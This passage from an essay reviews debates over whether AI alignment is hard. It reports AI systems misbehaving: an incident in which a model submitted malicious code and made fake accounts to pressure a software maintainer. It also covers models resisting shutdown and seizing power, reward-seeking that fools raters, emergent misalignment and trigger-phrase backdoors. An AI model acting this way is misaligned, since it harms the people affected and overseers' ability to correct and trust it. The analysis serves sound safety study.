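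Both conclusions remove the inconsistency. Which one a mind reaches depends on which feeling it trusts more, and perhaps on which it examines first. Two minds with the same feelings could reach very different conclusions, so minds with different drives have even less reason to agree. A mind that never felt horror at killing, for example, would have no such horror to extend to distant people.

Philosophers use the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state someone reaches by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Freivogel (2023) asks whether people who begin this process with different inputs reach similar results. In one computer model of the method, agents left to themselves tended to diverge, and limiting this took a good deal of support, such as shared intuitions about cases or a shared way of handling conflicts. The model is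 far simpler than a person, let alone an advanced AI, but its results are a reason to doubt that longer thinking is enough to make minds converge.

Soares appears to have thought that humans have this kind of support. A passage in his style says that most people have absorbed similar enough values and "reflective machinery" to "converge to roughly the same place". One reader preferred a weaker claim, and thought it plausible that at a high enough level of abstraction most people's preferences converge on human flourishing, which many different worlds could satisfy. For example, someone who loves seafood and hates pizza and someone with the opposite tastes both like to eat what tastes good to them, and a world where both can do so would suit them both.

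This works well for dinner because neither person minds what the other eats, but less well if one of them thinks eating fish is wrong and wants everyone to stop. Appealing to the more general principle that "people live by their own values" then settles the dispute in favour of the person who wants to be left alone. The reader's claim is still reasonable if it means that some worlds would please most people very much, but it doesn't follow that each person, thinking alone, would arrive at the same values.

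Even if humans would converge on the same values after reflection, that would be little evidence about AI. Humans have nearly the same genes, similar brains and long childhoods in the care of other humans. They would therefore be about as likely to agree whether reflection leads every mind to the same values or only minds that start out very alike. An AI with a different starting point might reflect just as carefully and become more consistent in wanting something else. Pope, though optimistic, saw some risk that AI systems that keep refining their own training data could create a feedback loop that moves them away from values compatible with human ones.

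### Learning by imitation

However, a language model may not start so far from humans. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argued that such models get their abilities mostly by imitation, which works unlike anything in a brain. During its main training, a model that encounters "a" as the next letter in a text becomes more likely to produce "a" in that context, so what it observes turns directly into what it does. The model also picks up human-like desires and habits, because they underlie the behaviour in the text.

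Byrnes gave partly made-up figures for a model's chance of producing a correct proof of a hard theorem. The chance is 10^-50 before training, 0.1% after the model has learned to imitate text, and 30% after all later training with rewards. Measured in bits, the first increase is about 156 and the second about 8, so imitation accounts for roughly 95% of the total improvement. If that is even approximately right, neither evolution nor a human childhood is a close model for these systems, and their resemblance to people is less surprising than Soares's argument suggests.

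Byrnes expects more advanced AI to learn as brains do, from rewards and without this kind of imitation. Such a system would learn how to get ice cream by watching a man queue for it, but watching him wouldn't make it want ice cream or care whether he got his. Most people pick up some of what others want and feel, and Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives that nobody yet knows how to write into a reward. He also thinks language models will become less trustworthy as developers train them more heavily to succeed at tasks.

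Byrnes's position on evolution therefore falls between the two camps. He names the analogy as one of three main reasons why he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, yet he expects brain-like AI to be ruthless unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough. His review of the dispute, *Sharp Left Turn Discourse* (2025), includes a character, Ev, who gives humans only some basic desires, such as those for food and comfort. A reader objected that developers have much better tools than Ev. Language models already understand people very well, and developers can train them on a written description of how to behave. Those advantages help with systems that learn by imitation, but understanding people would not help with the kind of AI that Byrnes expects unless training also made it care about them.

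## Can deliberate training give an AI the values people want?

Fernandez took from Pope the hope that if developers reward an AI for enough of the things people want, its values might end up close enough to human ones. This hope doesn't depend on luck, because developers will try to make their systems good.

### Rewards for many kinds of good behaviour

For language models, the best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that has already learned to continue human text. People read pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score:

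chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answers A and B score equally, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%, and if A leads by 2 points, it is about 88%. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The comparisons can cover honesty, tact, refusing to help with crimes and much else, without anyone having to define them.

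In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, an opponent who appears to be Pope said that RLHF and the imitation of human examples had probably already solved alignment, though he allowed that things he didn't know about machine learning could make the problem very hard. Pope also expects RLHF to keep working as the technology changes. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he considered a "learned optimizer", a network that takes over adjusting another network. He thought developers could still use it with RLHF, perhaps after some retraining, and called such problems "ordinary engineering challenges".

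According to one reader's summary of the chat, Soares replied that there are many ways to get anything done, so rewarding an AI for what people want probably won't make it value what they value. In the same summary, Fernandez agreed but had no strong argument for it. Another reader objected that such reasoning would also have ruled out GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, because there are more ways to predict text well than to predict it in a way that is useful to people. This objection is fair against the bare claim that there are many ways, but Soares's reply is stronger if one asks which goals would earn different rewards.

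Suppose a network could develop either a desire to help people or a desire for people to approve of its answers. When the people rating the answers judge correctly, both desires lead to the same answer, so even a million such examples wouldn't favour one desire over the other. But if a false proof would convince the raters, the approval-seeking network presents it and gets the higher score, so training favours the wrong desire. Rewarding many kinds of behaviour rules out many bad goals, but not this one unless the raters become harder to fool. Pope acknowledged that rewarding only the right behaviour isn't easy.

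### Good behaviour in a simulation

The third part of the chat was about training an agent in a simulation, where developers control everything the agent encounters. Soares had already described such a case in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). A fictional company called OpenMind trains AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds, and the systems learn to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. The systems let certain characters remove them from a game, which is meant as practice for being shut down. They also don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral questions correctly, so the staff conclude that alignment was easy.

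Soares expects that when a system takes the "sharp left turn" and masters subjects such as physics and bioengineering, its good thinking habits will carry over but its acceptance of shutdown will fail. A system learns the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, because false beliefs tend to cause trouble whatever it is trying to do. Nothing comparable corrects its goals, since it can think accurately while pursuing almost any goal. As its reasoning improves, it finds more reasons to keep checking its evidence, but also more reasons to avoid shutdown, which would set back most goals.

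A commenter on the essay asked why AI systems would become coherent in pursuing goals before they became superhuman scientists, or at about the same time. The commenter compared this expectation to that of someone before the industrial revolution who knows that matter and energy are equivalent, and concludes that people who can harness huge amounts of energy will soon create huge amounts of matter. That conclusion would be wrong, because making even a small amount of matter takes an enormous amount of energy. Similarly, good science and the determined pursuit of goals could have a common logical basis and still arrive decades apart. If they do, developers could get a lot of help from AI systems that are still bundles of trained habits. Soares's argument therefore gives a reason to expect trouble eventually, but little indication of when.

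He also doubts that better simulations would settle the matter. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he imagines a country that considers making Bob its dictator and tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the real job. As real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which is a very different option from abusing pretend power while everyone watches. Developers can deceive an AI about its situation more thoroughly than a town can deceive Bob. But they would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know that the deception puts it in the same state of mind as real power would, and Soares believes they are nowhere near having one.

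### Why Belrose and Pope expect control to be easy

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They start from the fact that people already influence one another's values fairly well with very poor tools. Parents and employers can reward, punish and explain, but they can't inspect a person's brain, undo a bad lesson, or try 50 approaches on copies of the same person.

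AI developers can do the equivalent of all three. They can copy a system, restore an earlier version and run it through the same situation thousands of times. Belrose and Pope call AI systems "white boxes", because developers can read every number in a network and gradient descent can adjust each one directly. They compare this with the brain's reward circuits, which also act from the inside and reliably produce traits such as empathy for friends and family.

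They also argue that values are easy to learn. Children pick up basic morality before they can do much harm, and moral judgements appear throughout the text on which language models train. A model should therefore absorb those values before it is clever enough to deceive its trainers. Each generation of controllable systems can help people control the next. They also expect an AI to protect people because it shares human values, even if it eventually thinks too fast for people to supervise.

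The practical advantages are real, and the comparison with parents is useful because parents succeed with so little. But human children are born with social drives that evolution supplied. The term "white box" can also mislead, because someone can see every number in a network without knowing its goals. Gradient descent can adjust all of those numbers, but it moves them towards whatever earns a higher score. If the raters reward the false proof, direct access to the network makes it learn the wrong lesson more efficiently. The claim about early learning matters most for Soares, because understanding morality and caring about it could develop at different times.

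### What human text adds

The reader who summarised the chat suggested that Pope's optimism might come from language. If training makes a system use human concepts and patterns of thought, it has far fewer ways to get things done. A language model is trained on text in which people make promises, break them and resent those who break them, so a little feedback about promises can draw on much of what the model already represents. A robot that has only played simulated games may have no concept of a promise. In the terms of the counting argument, training data can in this way supply most of the bits needed to specify human values.

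However, the same text contains promises that people never meant to keep. To predict a novel, a model has to predict the murderer's words as well as the detective's. Soares argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that an AI's convincing answers to moral questions mostly show that it can predict how people would answer or what they want to hear. Such answers reveal little about what the AI pursues, just as playing a saint reveals little about how an actor treats people.

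The actor has a life outside the play, though, and a language model may not. If developers train a model to produce a helpful character's words in every conversation, the model need not have other desires behind the character. An optimist can say that the character's habits are the only values the system has. It would then matter how stable the character is, particularly when the system does something other than talk.

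One of the two men, probably Soares, asked whether the hope would be lost with something like AutoGPT. AutoGPT was a 2023 program that had a language model plan how to reach a goal, carried out the steps with tools such as a web browser, and fed the results back to the model for the next step. A reader answered that such systems need separate analysis, but that if the model never thinks of killing humans, its plans are less likely to result in killing them.

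That is reasonable for a program that only strings together a model's ordinary thoughts, and people can read the plan as well. But a rare failure is more likely to occur during a long task. If a model has a harmful idea in 1 of every 10,000 steps and always acts on it, a 1,000-step task has about a 10% chance of including a harmful action. Developers also now train models directly on long tasks and reward success. The reader's "never" has to hold after that training too, and the resulting agent may have learned habits that no character in its training text had.

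### What happened when language models misbehaved

In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues tested how stable the helpful character is. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for ordinary help and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples discussed ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code.

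On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. In a control experiment, the model learned to write the same kind of flawed code for users who requested it for a computer security class, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to other questions. The researchers also trained a version to write flawed code only when a request contained a trigger phrase, and it gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the phrase was present.

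The result counts against the expectation that training changes only the behaviour it targets. A developer who ran the usual tests on the version with the trigger would have found little wrong with it, which supports Soares's warning that an AI can give good answers during a test and behave quite differently elsewhere.

It also counts against his picture of many independent "knobs". Training the model on examples of one bad habit changed its attitudes to power, violence and honesty together. A correlation like this can help developers, because training on a few good habits might improve many others. The control experiment suggests that the model responded to the apparent intent behind the code rather than the code alone, which requires something like a human concept of betrayal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training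 on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a model that had changed this way. That is encouraging as long as someone notices the problem and the model can't prevent the repair.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. According to the institute, which described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), no harm resulted. Anthropic published its own account the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

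The institute then replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked about the attack separately, the model often said it would be harmful. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested.

The institute's findings fit Soares's distinction between judging an action correctly and being moved by that judgement. The model had evidently learned enough from people to recognise the harm, but this knowledge didn't restrain it enough while it worked on the task. The replays don't show that it had an alien goal. A person absorbed in winning can also do things they would condemn in a calmer moment, and the model may not have believed what the institute told it about the target. Newer models attacked less often, which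 optimists can cite as the kind of improvement they predict. But those models may have held back partly because they suspected a test, in which case the lower rate is weaker evidence of what they would do outside one.

### Many hurdles

In the fourth part of the chat, Soares said he didn't think alignment was "all that hard", though he is often taken to think it is an almost impossible technical problem. He was pessimistic because he saw many separate hurdles and expected humanity to "flub at least one (and probably lots)". One reader who thought alignment was achievable found this "disturbingly compelling", because Soares's pessimism no longer depended on an assumption the reader rejected.

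Soares had made the same point in 2022, when he compared alignment to mastering an ordinary scientific field. Humanity has done that many times, but usually with the chance to study the dangerous thing at length before its survival depended on the answer. Suppose there are ten hurdles and humanity has a 90% chance of clearing each one. If the hurdles are independent, the chance of clearing them all is

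0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9^10 ≈ 35%

So a person can be optimistic about every hurdle and still expect failure overall. But with these numbers, the chance of missing two or more is only about 26%, so Soares's "probably lots" implies more hurdles or worse odds. With a 70% chance of clearing each hurdle, humanity would miss three on average and clear all ten less than 3% of the time.

The independence assumption matters a lot. In the table below, each hurdle always has a 90% chance, and only how much they depend on each other changes.

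| How the hurdles are connected | Chance of clearing all ten |
|---|---|
| Humanity never misses more than one | 0% |
| They are independent | 35% |
| Equal chances of a careful world (99% each) and a careless one (81% each) | 51% |
| Humanity clears all of them or none | 90% |

The three obstacles that Soares describes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* are connected in ways that both help and hurt the chance of overcoming them all. Two are that regulators can't tell real solutions from fake ones and that a theory of AI minds must work the first time it matters. A mature science of AI would make both easier to overcome, which raises the chance of overcoming them together. The third is that understanding AI well enough to aim it also shows people how to make it more powerful, so progress on understanding could leave less time for everything else.

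Second chances matter even more, because if humanity could try each hurdle twice, with an independent 90% chance each time, it would clear each one 99% of the time and all ten about 90% of the time. Belrose and Pope's argument about copying and restoring systems is essentially an argument that there will be many attempts. Soares agrees that developers can repeat laboratory tests, but says they cannot repeat the moment when an AI first has a real opportunity to take over. His example is Newton's physics, which passed an enormous number of tests but would still have given wrong results for a spacecraft sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

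A commenter replied by comparing AI to early flight. The Wright brothers learned to control their aircraft by building better gliders, and in the process found that much of the published theory was wrong. Similarly, the commenter argued, researchers can't work out how to steer advanced AI until they have fairly advanced AI to study. That may well be right, but a crashed glider endangered only its pilot, and others who wanted to fly could learn from the crash.

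Multiplying stages can also make a catastrophe look unlikely. A sceptic can list ten things that must all go wrong before AI kills everyone, give each a modest probability, and get a tiny number. That number is too low if failure at one stage makes failure at the next more likely, or if there is another route to the same outcome. Soares's argument likewise works only if humanity needs to clear each hurdle. He has allowed that good enough technical solutions might, in principle, make some of the political ones unnecessary.

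### Must a safe AI have human-like motives?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and Yudkowsky say, without the hedging of the chat, that they expect everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. They argue that training gives an AI strange preferences that are only loosely related to what its developers rewarded, and that a superintelligence could satisfy those preferences better in a world without people. Soares discussed goodness as a narrow target while talking about the book in *EP 327* of Jim Rutt's podcast.

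The book's position is compatible with "not all that hard", because it concerns what happens if people go ahead without the understanding they need. But Soares and Yudkowsky are much more certain than the hurdles argument can justify. Ten hurdles, each with a 90% chance of being cleared, would be a good reason to stop, but they would leave about a one-in-three chance of survival. To conclude that "everyone dies", Soares and Yudkowsky also need their claim that strange preferences in a superintelligence are nearly always fatal.

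Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope had attacked, disputed that claim in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He accepts that AI systems may well have alien motivations, but argues that they can still follow instructions safely in the situations they actually face where bad behaviour would be disastrous. In his view, people need an AI that does useful work and doesn't try to seize power when it has the chance, not one whose values they would trust to remake the universe.

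Grace's comparison with faces illustrates the difference. A network that goes wrong only on images found by an extreme search is still useful to someone who never runs such a search. Similarly, an AI might reliably refuse to lie to the people it works for, even if it has an odd idea of honesty that would go wrong if the AI redesigned society around honesty.

Carlsmith's proposal depends on an AI reliably refusing to seize power, even if its other motives remain strange. This is a much easier target than full agreement with human values, and it weakens the argument that an AI with alien motives would be fatal. Soares's dictator example still applies, because the refusal must hold the first time the AI has a real chance to take power, and developers can simulate that situation but can't safely rehearse it. An AI looking for the best way to achieve a goal may also search out extreme cases, including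 plans that its training never covered, and its refusal must hold up against that search.
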